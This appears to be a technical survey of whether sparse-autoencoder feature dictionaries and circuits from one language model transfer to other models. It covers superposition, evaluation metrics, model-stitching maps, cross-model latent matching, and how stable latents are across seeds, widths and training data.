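# Whether feature dictionaries and circuits transfer between language models, and whether non-specialists can use them

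## Feature dictionaries, circuits and what it means to transfer them

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) by passing long lists of numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Its designers choose the arithmetic and the training data, but training sets the numbers, which come without labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what these numbers represent. Two of its main products are feature dictionaries, which list directions in a model's internal numbers that correspond to recognisable properties of text, and circuits, which trace how such properties lead to an output.

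Researchers usually build feature dictionaries and circuits for a single model, and the people who read them usually know that model well. New models come out too often for anyone to study each one this way. This has led to interest in whether a dictionary or circuit from one model also works on another that nobody has examined, and whether someone without specialist training could use it there.

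### Activations, features and superposition

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The adding is done by two components: attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information held at one token. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

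h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [attention(k) + MLP(k)], for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h(0) is the vector of numbers that represents the token as it enters the model. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token.

A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that a feature is a direction in activation space, and that the property is more strongly present the further an activation extends along that direction. This assumption is an approximation, and Barez and colleagues list cases where it fails, but most of the tools depend on it.

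A single number in the vector, or a single neuron in an MLP, usually doesn't stand for just one feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

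*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows how this can work with a small network that compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter hidden vector h = Wx. The network then estimates the original values as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the smallest case, two features share one hidden number, with h = x₁ − x₂ and b = 0. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, then h = 1 and the network recovers (1, 0). If only the second is present, with value 1, then h = −1 and it recovers (0, 1). If both are present with value 1, then h = 0 and the network outputs (0, 0), losing both. The scheme therefore works as long as the two features seldom occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that as the features get rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers almost all of their variance in one dimension, while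 every linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained.

It is less certain how much of this holds in real models. *Toy Models of Superposition* says that superposition is likely to generalise, but that the geometry of the toy results is much more doubtful. Neurons that respond to several features don't prove that a model uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating perfectly separate feature directions away from the neuron axes makes each neuron respond to several features without any superposition.

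### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, and there are more of them than the activations have dimensions, we can try to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the list. The version below comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), who trained an SAE with 16 million units on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

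Let x be an activation with d numbers and let n be the number of units in the dictionary, called latents, with n much larger than d. The SAE computes

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder E is a matrix with n rows, and each row measures how far x − b points in one direction. TopK keeps the k largest of these n measurements and sets the rest to zero. The decoder D has n columns, each a direction in activation space, and b is a learned offset. Suppose there are five latents, k is 2, and the encoder gives (0.1, 2.3, −0.4, 1.7, 0.2). TopK turns this into (0, 2.3, 0, 1.7, 0), and the reconstruction x̂ is 2.3 times the second column of D, plus 1.7 times the fourth, plus b.

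To train the SAE, one runs the model over a large body of text, collects activations at one layer, and adjusts E, D and b to make the squared error small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

Nobody chooses the features in advance. Older SAEs used ReLU in place of TopK and added a penalty λ‖z‖₁ to the loss, which controls the number of active latents only indirectly and also shrinks their activations towards zero. TopK sets the number directly. Some latents permanently stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues saw this happen to up to 90% of latents without countermeasures, and to 7% in their largest SAE with countermeasures.

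The result is a set of numbered directions, or latents, without names. To label a latent, researchers search a large corpus for the passages on which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common. A predictable error is a label that is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every use of "stop" got a high score, even though it matched many wrong passages along with the right ones. Latents also can't be counted as features, since one feature of the model may be spread over several latents. Shi and colleagues cite a warning from the team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, that having 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

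### How to tell whether a dictionary works

Variance explained compares the reconstruction error with the error of a constant guess, the mean activation x̄:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than the constant. The measure gives weight to directions along which activations vary a lot, whether or not the model uses them much. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2024) in which 593 latents of an ordinary SAE clustered around one high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction at tokens after the first barely changed the model's output.

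A second measure puts the reconstruction back into the running model. The model's cross-entropy is its average penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next. One measures it three times: with the original activation, with x̂ in its place, and with the activation set to zero. Then

cross-entropy recovered = (loss with zero − loss with x̂) / (loss with zero − original loss)

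If the loss were 12.0 with the activation set to zero, 2.2 with x̂ and 2.0 with the original, the score would be 98%. This score is flattering because setting a whole activation to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, yet Gao and colleagues calculate that GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Some researchers use the mean activation instead of zero. If that baseline gave a loss of 7.0 in the same example, the same dictionary would score 96%, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

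Neither measure shows whether a particular latent does what its label suggests. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation, or removing that direction, while the model runs and seeing what changes. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether the intervention also affects other concepts.

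### Circuits and transcoders

A circuit is a set of model parts or features, and the causal links between them, that carries out some behaviour. The best-known example involves induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains A B C and later A B, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier B and raises the probability of C. The parts of this circuit are pieces of the architecture, but a circuit can also consist of features. MLPs make feature circuits harder to analyse, because the effect of one feature on another through an MLP changes with the input.

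A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to imitate an MLP by predicting the MLP's output from its input through a few active latents. Shi and colleagues explain that an earlier latent's direct contribution to a later, active one is then the earlier latent's activation multiplied by a fixed number computed from the transcoders' weights alone. An attribution graph maps these contributions for one prompt. The fixed number describes the model only as far as the transcoders imitate its MLPs accurately. The calculation also takes the model's attention patterns as given.

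### Why a dictionary does not simply run on another model

The most obvious obstacle to transfer is a difference in activation size. An encoder built for activations of 768 numbers cannot process activations of 1,024, because the matrix multiplication is undefined.

Even models of the same width can represent the same features along different directions. If you rotate a model's whole residual stream and adjust every component that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model computes exactly what it did before, but every feature lies along a different direction. The axes are therefore arbitrary in principle, and there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to share them.

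*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) discusses evidence that individual coordinates do carry special significance in trained transformers, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the effect disappears when a small 12-million-parameter model is trained with a simpler algorithm, SGD, instead. The transfer would still fail, though, because even if some axes matter within each model, nothing makes axis 200 in one model mean the same as axis 200 in another.

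A two-dimensional example shows how a dictionary can fail when applied to another model. Suppose model A represents "French" along (1, 0) and "program code" along (0, 1), while model B does the reverse. A's dictionary has a French latent whose encoder row is (1, 0), with no offset. On a French text, A's activation is (3, 0), so the latent's value is 3. On the same text, B's activation is (0, 3), so applying A's latent to it gives 0 and misses the French. On a page of program code, B's activation is (2, 0), so A's latent gives 2, falsely indicating French.

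The remedy is to run both models on the same texts, collect the pairs of activations, and fit a matrix M that takes B's activations as close as possible to A's:

choose M to minimise the sum of ‖M x_B − x_A‖² over all pairs

In the example, M swaps the two coordinates, so it takes (0, 3) to (3, 0) and the French latent again has the value 3. How well a map works depends on the range of features in the matched texts used to fit it. If those texts were all French, the pairs would determine what M does to (0, 1) but not what it does to (1, 0), and the code latent could take any value.

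Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, use this method on real models, with an added offset. They train two maps together, M from B to A and N from A to B, with a penalty that encourages each to undo the other. Folding the maps into A's dictionary changes its encoder from E to EM and its decoder from D to ND, apart from the offsets, and produces an ordinary SAE that runs directly on B.

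If B is wider than A, everything this SAE reads or writes has to pass through A's smaller number of dimensions, so it can neither detect nor write anything outside a subspace of that size. Chen and colleagues give this as part of the reason their transferred SAEs did worse than native ones until they were trained further. Small technical choices can also make transfer harder. Gao and colleagues' public SAEs for GPT-2 rescale each activation before encoding it, which doesn't combine easily with a map fitted on raw activations, and Chen and colleagues trained their own GPT-2 SAEs instead.

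### Four things that might transfer

"The dictionary transfers" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

In the strongest form of transfer, the weights E, D and b from model A work unchanged on model B. They explain much of the variance in B's activations and raise its cross-entropy only slightly. This requires the two models to have equal widths and features that lie in nearly the same directions.

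A weaker version of transfer keeps the dictionary's weights fixed but fits a small map between the dictionary and the new model, B. Fitting the map requires access to B's activations and a set of matched texts. Chen and colleagues found that, once they had stored the activations, fitting the map took much less compute than training an SAE. A shared dictionary goes further, with one set of latents and separate input and output maps for each of several models.

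A latent's label is a claim about which texts activate it, established on model A. Even if the latent reconstructs model B's activations quite well, it may respond to somewhat different texts, so one has to check its most activating texts again on B. One could also transfer labels without transferring any weights, by training a new dictionary on B, finding the latents that respond to the same texts as A's, and copying A's labels to them.

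A feature's causal role, meaning what the model does with it, can also differ between models. Shi and colleagues report an example from work by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) on Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. Disabling a single neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The label "French" fits in both, but anyone who assumed the neuron mattered as much in the larger model as in the smaller one would be badly wrong. Only an intervention on the new model can show how much the feature matters there.

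### Three kinds of unseen model

The target model is the model one wants to examine, and it is unseen if it was not used to make the tool. How hard the transfer is likely to be depends a good deal on how the target is related to the model the tool came from.

A fine-tune is the model most similar to the original. It starts from the original's weights and changes them by further training, for instance to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. It has the same width and usually the same tokeniser (the rule that splits text into tokens). Its features start exactly where the original's are, but how far training moves them is an open question. This is the case in which reusing the dictionary's weights unchanged is a serious option.

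Models of different sizes in the same family usually differ in width and number of layers, so transfer requires a map between them and a decision about which layers correspond. They normally share a tokeniser and much of their training data. Chen and colleagues studied such pairs from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. This category also includes models of the same size and design retrained from a different random start, since their axes may differ even though their widths match.

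Models from different families may differ in width, depth, architecture, training data and tokeniser. Different tokenisers make it harder to fit a map between the models' activations. If one model splits "interpretability" into two tokens and the other into four, whoever fits the map has to decide which activations to pair.

### What a specialist decides

Even with a good dictionary in hand, an analyst makes a series of choices that no label makes for them.

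- Which layer and which part of the model to look at. Gao and colleagues went five-sixths of the way through the GPT-4 series and three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small, hoping for a layer rich in features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. With a transferred dictionary there is also the matching layer to find. Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in one model and took the layer in the other whose activations correlated best with it.
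- Which dictionary to use. SAEs come in several designs and many widths, and the number of active latents is a free choice; Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range for TopK. They find no design that is best everywhere, and remark that selecting the best settings can take a lot of time.
- Which prompts to run. A latent for some hidden habit will stay silent unless a prompt brings the habit out.
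- Which latents to trust. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for "starts with S" that fails to respond to the word "short", because a narrower latent for "short" has taken over its job. Somebody who read only the labels would conclude that the word does not start with S.
- Which intervention to run, how strongly, and what to conclude from it. If removing a feature changes nothing, the feature may be irrelevant, or the model may hold the same information somewhere else.
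- Whether to use a dictionary at all. If the concept is known in advance, a simple classifier trained on the activations (a probe) is often the more direct instrument.

A tool counts as "usable without specialist knowledge" if a person who could not make any of these choices can give it a model and a question and get an answer that is right about as often as a specialist's, with some warning when it is likely to be wrong. The tool can make the choices itself or come with defaults that work on models its makers never saw.

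Putting trained dictionaries online meets only part of this standard. Neuronpedia, a public platform, provides SAEs for Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Its users don't have to train the SAEs themselves, but they still have to choose the layer, prompts, latents and intervention, and they can study only models for which someone has already trained SAEs.

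## The case that models share features, so one dictionary can serve many

The idea of reusing interpretability work began with image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks, the third of which, universality, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". If this is true in its strongest sense, they wrote, researchers might fill in a "periodic table of visual features" once and use it for every model. If it is mostly false, researchers will have to pick a handful of important models and "hope they stop changing every year". They also allowed for a middle case, in which some lessons carry over between models and others don't.

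Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, quoted this passage and applied the claim to language models. They noted that people who study attention often assume a kind of universality without saying so, for instance by expecting most transformers to have heads that attend to the previous token. They also described induction heads as universal in this sense.

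Olah and colleagues found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four image-model architectures, but called this evidence anecdotal. They suspected that features are universal across models, but admitted that these simple ones might be exceptions. They also explained that correlation alone wouldn't settle the matter, because different features, such as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, can respond to many of the same pictures. Better evidence would show that carefully characterised features recur in many models, with the same weights connecting them.

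### From shared training to a simple map

The case for a reusable dictionary rests on three premises, and each one makes a prediction that can fail.

One reason to expect shared features is that language models learn from overlapping text and all predict the next token, so a feature that helps one should help the others. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument and adds that a good dictionary method should then find the feature in each model. If so, separately trained dictionaries should contain latents that fire on the same tokens, and the overlap should shrink as the training data diverge. For example, two of the paper's models each had a latent for abbreviations of the journal PLOS One in citations, because their training text was full of scientific papers, but such a latent would be of little use in a model trained on novels.

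But similar pressures on models' outputs don't guarantee similar internal workings. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, showing that networks can perform the same function even when their internal representations don't align.

Another premise is that the geometry of different models' representations converges. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on different data, even different kinds such as images and text, are converging on one representation of the reality behind the data. They attribute this to larger models and more varied training. For language models, the hypothesis predicts that as two models improve, they will increasingly represent the same texts as similar.

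The remaining premise is that features are directions. If it holds, a matrix might be enough to translate between models, but only with help from the other two premises. Suppose that models A and B have the same features, and that feature i has strength fᵢ on a given text in both. Then

x_A = Σ fᵢ aᵢ and x_B = Σ fᵢ bᵢ

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the feature's directions in the two models. A matrix M that translates B's activations into A's on every text has to satisfy M bᵢ = aᵢ for every feature. If B's feature directions were all linearly independent, such a matrix would always exist. Under superposition there are more features than dimensions, so once M fits some of the features, it has no freedom left for the rest.

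Two models can share the same features even though no linear map matches them all. For example, suppose models A and B each represent three features in two dimensions. In A the features lie along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and in B along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). A linear map M from B to A must leave every vector unchanged to get the first two right. But then B's third feature stays at (1, −1), at right angles to A's version, and a latent that detects A's direction gives zero. If the lengths of the directions and the angles between them matched in the two models, a rotation (possibly with a reflection) would work for every feature. So a simple map requires some agreement in geometry as well as shared features. The maps that Chen and colleagues fitted between models of one family are evidence that the geometry often agrees enough, at least among closely related models.

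### Matching latents between models

Bricken and colleagues tested the first prediction in about the easiest setting possible, using two one-layer transformers with the same design and training data but different random seeds. They trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on each model's MLP activations, then matched each latent in one dictionary to the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it best across a large set of tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the models' individual neurons in the same way.

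This suggests that latents are more reproducible than neurons, although some of the gap may be because each latent had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron only 512. Half of the latents had a best match below the median of 0.72. Bricken and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak matches. The dictionaries may have divided a broad feature in different ways, or the models may have learned different features. Only the second would count against universality, but either would make it harder to copy labels from one model to the other.

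Some good matches may also be weaker evidence of shared features than they seem. Bricken and colleagues shuffled a trained model's weights and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. The dictionary still contained many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", while most of the others made little sense. Single-token latents like these could match across two models that had learned nothing in common, and the median doesn't separate them from latents for more abstract properties.

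Latents that fire on the same tokens might still affect the model's output differently. Bricken and colleagues compared how much each latent directly raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. The two latents for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91, but their effects on these scores correlated at only 0.23. The PLOS One latents had an activation correlation of 0.98, yet their effects were negatively correlated, even though both strongly promote one token, the full stop that comes next.

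The negative correlation comes from the many tokens other than the one that actually came next. The models already give these tokens low probability, so the latents' effects on them hardly matter. When Bricken and colleagues counted only effects on the correct next tokens, latents that fired together also helped with the same predictions. This is easy to check in a one-layer model because its latents act almost directly on the output, whereas latents in a deeper model act through later layers.

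Bricken and colleagues called a match between two seeds "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for", so they also compared their latents with features reported in earlier work. They found counterparts to their German and French latents in other researchers' studies. They also found counterparts to their latents for hexadecimal numbers and base64 (a way of writing data as text) in their own earlier work on one-layer models of a different design. They did not find clear counterparts to the emotion neurons that Goh and colleagues had reported in a model of images and text. They cautiously concluded that "features have some existence beyond individual models".

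Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, compared two pairs of models. The first pair differs in size (Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters) and the second in generation (the 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 1 and Gemma 2). The models in each pair share a tokeniser, which the method requires. The study used existing dictionaries, with 32,768 latents for each Pythia model and 16,384 for each Gemma model.

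The study paired each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it best. It then asked whether the decoder directions of the paired latents were arranged alike, using two scores:

- SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) keeps the main directions of variation in each set and measures how well linear combinations of one set line up with linear combinations of the other.
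- RSA (representational similarity analysis) lists the distances between all the latents within each model and measures how well the two lists agree.

As a baseline, Lan and colleagues randomly shuffled the pairs and scored them again. They also compared groups of latents whose most active tokens belonged to one concept. The table gives SVCCA scores for a middle layer of each model, with the shuffled baseline after the slash.

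| Concept group | Pythia 70M and 160M | Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 / 0.05 | 0.46 / 0.06 |
| Calendar | 0.65 / 0.07 | 0.54 / 0.07 |
| Nature | 0.50 / 0.12 | 0.30 / 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 / 0.14 | 0.39 / 0.17 |
| People and roles | 0.50 / 0.15 | 0.66 / 0.15 |
| Emotions | 0.83 / 0.15 | 0.60 / 0.12 |

All of these except the Gemma score for countries were clearly better than chance. RSA scores for the same Pythia layers were much lower, at 0.46 for emotions, 0.09 for calendar words and 0.10 for time. The two results are compatible because SVCCA allows one set of directions to be stretched to fit the other, while RSA penalises stretching. SVCCA is the more relevant score for fitting a linear map, but the low RSA scores count against the view that the models have the same geometry.

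Lan and colleagues matched every latent to its closest partner, however poor the match, so their results don't show how many latents had no counterpart. They then dropped latents that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, along with pairs that shared none of their top tokens. Finally, they dropped cases where several latents had the same partner. For the layers in the table, this left 4,796 of 32,768 latents in Pythia (15%) and 3,553 of 16,384 in Gemma (22%). The rest may still have counterparts (a latent for commas, for example, may well have one), but the high scores describe only the minority that remained after filtering.

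The choice of latent pairs matters a great deal. In one comparison of two Pythia layers, removing the shared partners raised the overall SVCCA score from 0.03 to 0.35. The Pythia text sample was also small, at 30,000 tokens. A latent active on one token in 10,000 would fire about three times in that sample, which is very little data for a correlation. Lan and colleagues conclude that some regions of the feature spaces are similar and many are not, and that the mismatches could come from differences between the models or from the limits of SAEs. They ran no interventions, so they did not test whether matched latents have the same effect in each model.

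### Does the convergence hold up at scale?

Koepke and colleagues went after the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis itself. Huh and colleagues had compared image models with language models by checking whether they agree on which items are close together. For each item, one finds its k nearest neighbours according to each model and calculates

score = (number of neighbours in common) / k

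and then averages over all the items. The original test used 1,024 pictures with captions and k = 10. Koepke and colleagues repeated it with DINOv2, an image model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, and got 0.135, against about 0.01 by chance. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead, the score fell to 0.008.

This is because the models agree on broad categories but not on the detail within them, and a small collection contains few close neighbours to disagree about. If it has only a handful of cars, both models will pick those as the neighbours of a car. With millions of items to choose from, the image model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model may pick a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew.

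Huh and colleagues found that better language models agree more with image models, but this predicted trend has also weakened. Across 55 language models, Koepke and colleagues found that recent ones no longer follow it when "better" is measured by reasoning benchmarks, though it partly continues on older tests of language prediction.

This is a serious problem for the claim that all networks are converging, but it matters much less for sharing a dictionary between language models. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept far higher scores in the enlarged collections, between 0.35 and 0.62. In another test, which used detailed captions of ImageNet pictures, six language models from different families ordered the items within each category in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

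Those numbers are encouraging for the universality view, and they come from its critics, but they don't show that the models share features. Distances between whole activations depend mostly on whatever varies most, so two models could have almost identical distances while differing in thousands of rare features. Captions also cover a narrow range of text, and a dictionary for auditing has to work on code, arguments and lies too.

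Researchers disagree somewhat about how to interpret even the surviving agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected similarity scores for the effect of network size. According to Koepke and colleagues, this removed most of the evidence for global convergence but left the agreement between near neighbours intact. They argue that "near" in that test meant roughly the closest 1%, so what survived was again coarse agreement on categories.

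### Paying for labels once

Universality is useful in practice largely because dictionaries are expensive to train and label. Bricken and colleagues estimate that a dictionary with 100 latents per neuron, for a single MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have about 20 billion parameters, and they warn that training a dictionary could cost more than training the model. Someone then has to label the latents. SharedSAE and the Universal Activation Bus, two attempts from 2026 to serve several models with one dictionary, argue that researchers should do this labelling only once.

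A rough calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let T be the cost of training a dictionary and L the cost of labelling it. For N models,

separate dictionaries cost N × (T + L)

one shared dictionary costs T + L + N × (m + v)

where m is the cost of attaching a model and v the cost of checking that the labels still hold there. If T + L is 100 units and m + v is 10, then ten models cost 1,000 units with separate dictionaries and 200 with a shared one.

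The saving is real only if v is small. Checking a random sample of latents takes little work, but it gives only an error rate and doesn't identify the bad labels. If a sample suggested that 10% of the labels in a dictionary of 16 million latents were wrong, the user would expect about 1.6 million wrong labels but wouldn't know which they were. Checking every latent would find them, but v would then approach L, leaving mostly the saving on training. The economic case is therefore strongest for uses that tolerate some wrong labels, such as a first search for latents to examine more closely, and weakest when a decision depends on one particular latent.

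## The case that a dictionary belongs to the model it was trained on

Labelling a dictionary once and reusing it makes sense only if there is a definite list of features to label, and the opposing view is that there may not be one. A dictionary depends on the model, but also on the dictionary's random initialization, the text that supplied the activations, the number of latents and the layer. If changing any of these gives a different list for the same model, then much of what one would carry over to another model was not a fact about the first model.

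### Neurons in models that differ only by seed

The early evidence concerned neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random seeds. They chose the most favourable conditions so that the result would be a rough upper limit on universality between models that differ more.

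They ran the models on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it best. Some correlation will appear by chance when there are tens of thousands of candidates, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and subtracted:

excess correlation = average best correlation with real neurons − average best correlation with mixed neurons

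Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if the excess was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed, along with a similar share in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. These neurons usually had clear meanings. One, for example, responds when the previous token contains a comma. They argued that if low-level details differed completely between models, it would make less sense to study them by hand and more sense to invest in automated methods.

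*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through to 5.7% at three-quarters, and over 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold. At the last checkpoint it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. Nandan and colleagues report that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than switching off all the others. This is surprising because the others make up about 94% of the neurons, and it would be good to see the result replicated before relying on it.

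One reply is that neurons are the wrong unit to compare, because two models with the same features can spread them across their neurons differently. Bricken and colleagues found higher correlations for latents than for neurons, which supports this reply. The same kind of test, run on dictionaries, produced a more serious challenge.

### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the seed for the SAEs' starting weights differed, so any difference between the two dictionaries had to come from dictionary training.

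Latents come in an arbitrary order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. They paired the latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. That allows an angle of about 45 degrees, which is hard to reach by chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries and matched them again, and no pair reached 0.7.

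The two Pythia dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of these unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well (0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1). The most similar latent in the other dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer words. Someone with only the other dictionary could not tell that the citation latent was missing.

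Overlap fell as the dictionaries got wider and as k, the number of active latents, increased. It rose with longer training. SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty showed more overlap than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the incomplete overlap to the many local minima of the training loss, and conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured the same thing on a larger scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is well above the earlier 42%, perhaps because they compared only decoder directions and used half as many latents, on a different model. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The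 table shows their results for several SAE designs, all with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| SAE design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
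| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

With TopK, better reconstruction came with less stability. The ReLU dictionary was the most stable but explained the least variance. More training made the TopK dictionaries more stable, but their unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

A poor choice of settings can make latents far less likely to recur across training runs. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs at each of three values of k on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. At k = 64, 64% of latents had a match in both of the other runs, compared with 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 rarely fired, but even among the active ones, only about 16% were stable.

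### Width, data and layer

Changing the width of a dictionary changes what its latents mean. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If reconstruction improved, the latent had added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the latent had duplicated information that was already there.

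Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one, which had 768 latents. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On tokens where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 22% higher than elsewhere, compared with 13% for the larger one. The smaller dictionary seems to miss some of the information this latent captures, rather than representing it with other latents.

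However, some of the extra latents in a wider dictionary can be combinations of features that a smaller one already represents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one active at a time, so training for sparsity favours it even though it contains no new information. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people and German, among others. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these breakdowns leave out a lot.

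In the same study, Leask and colleagues also compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width and found that 94% of the latents matched, so seeds don't always matter much. They had used a sparsity penalty, which fits the high stability of the ReLU dictionary in the table above. But someone still has to pick a width, and they found no width that was right for every task.

A dictionary can only separate features that vary separately in its training text. Suppose two features, with directions a and b, always occur together and with equal strength. Their combined contribution to any activation is then a multiple of a + b, and a single latent in that direction reconstructs it perfectly. More text with the same pattern would provide no evidence that there are two features.

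*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's test for shared latents. For BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents, the shared fraction rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. For ReLU it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these sizes, so two dictionaries can reconstruct a model's activations about equally well and still have mostly different latents.

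The choice of activations mattered too. When Ghosh and colleagues picked activations that were far apart instead of picking at random, the latents were easier to label in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite Cho and colleagues (2025), who reported better agreement between seeds after training on text that the model itself had generated. The best training text would then differ for each model, which would make a dictionary harder to share.

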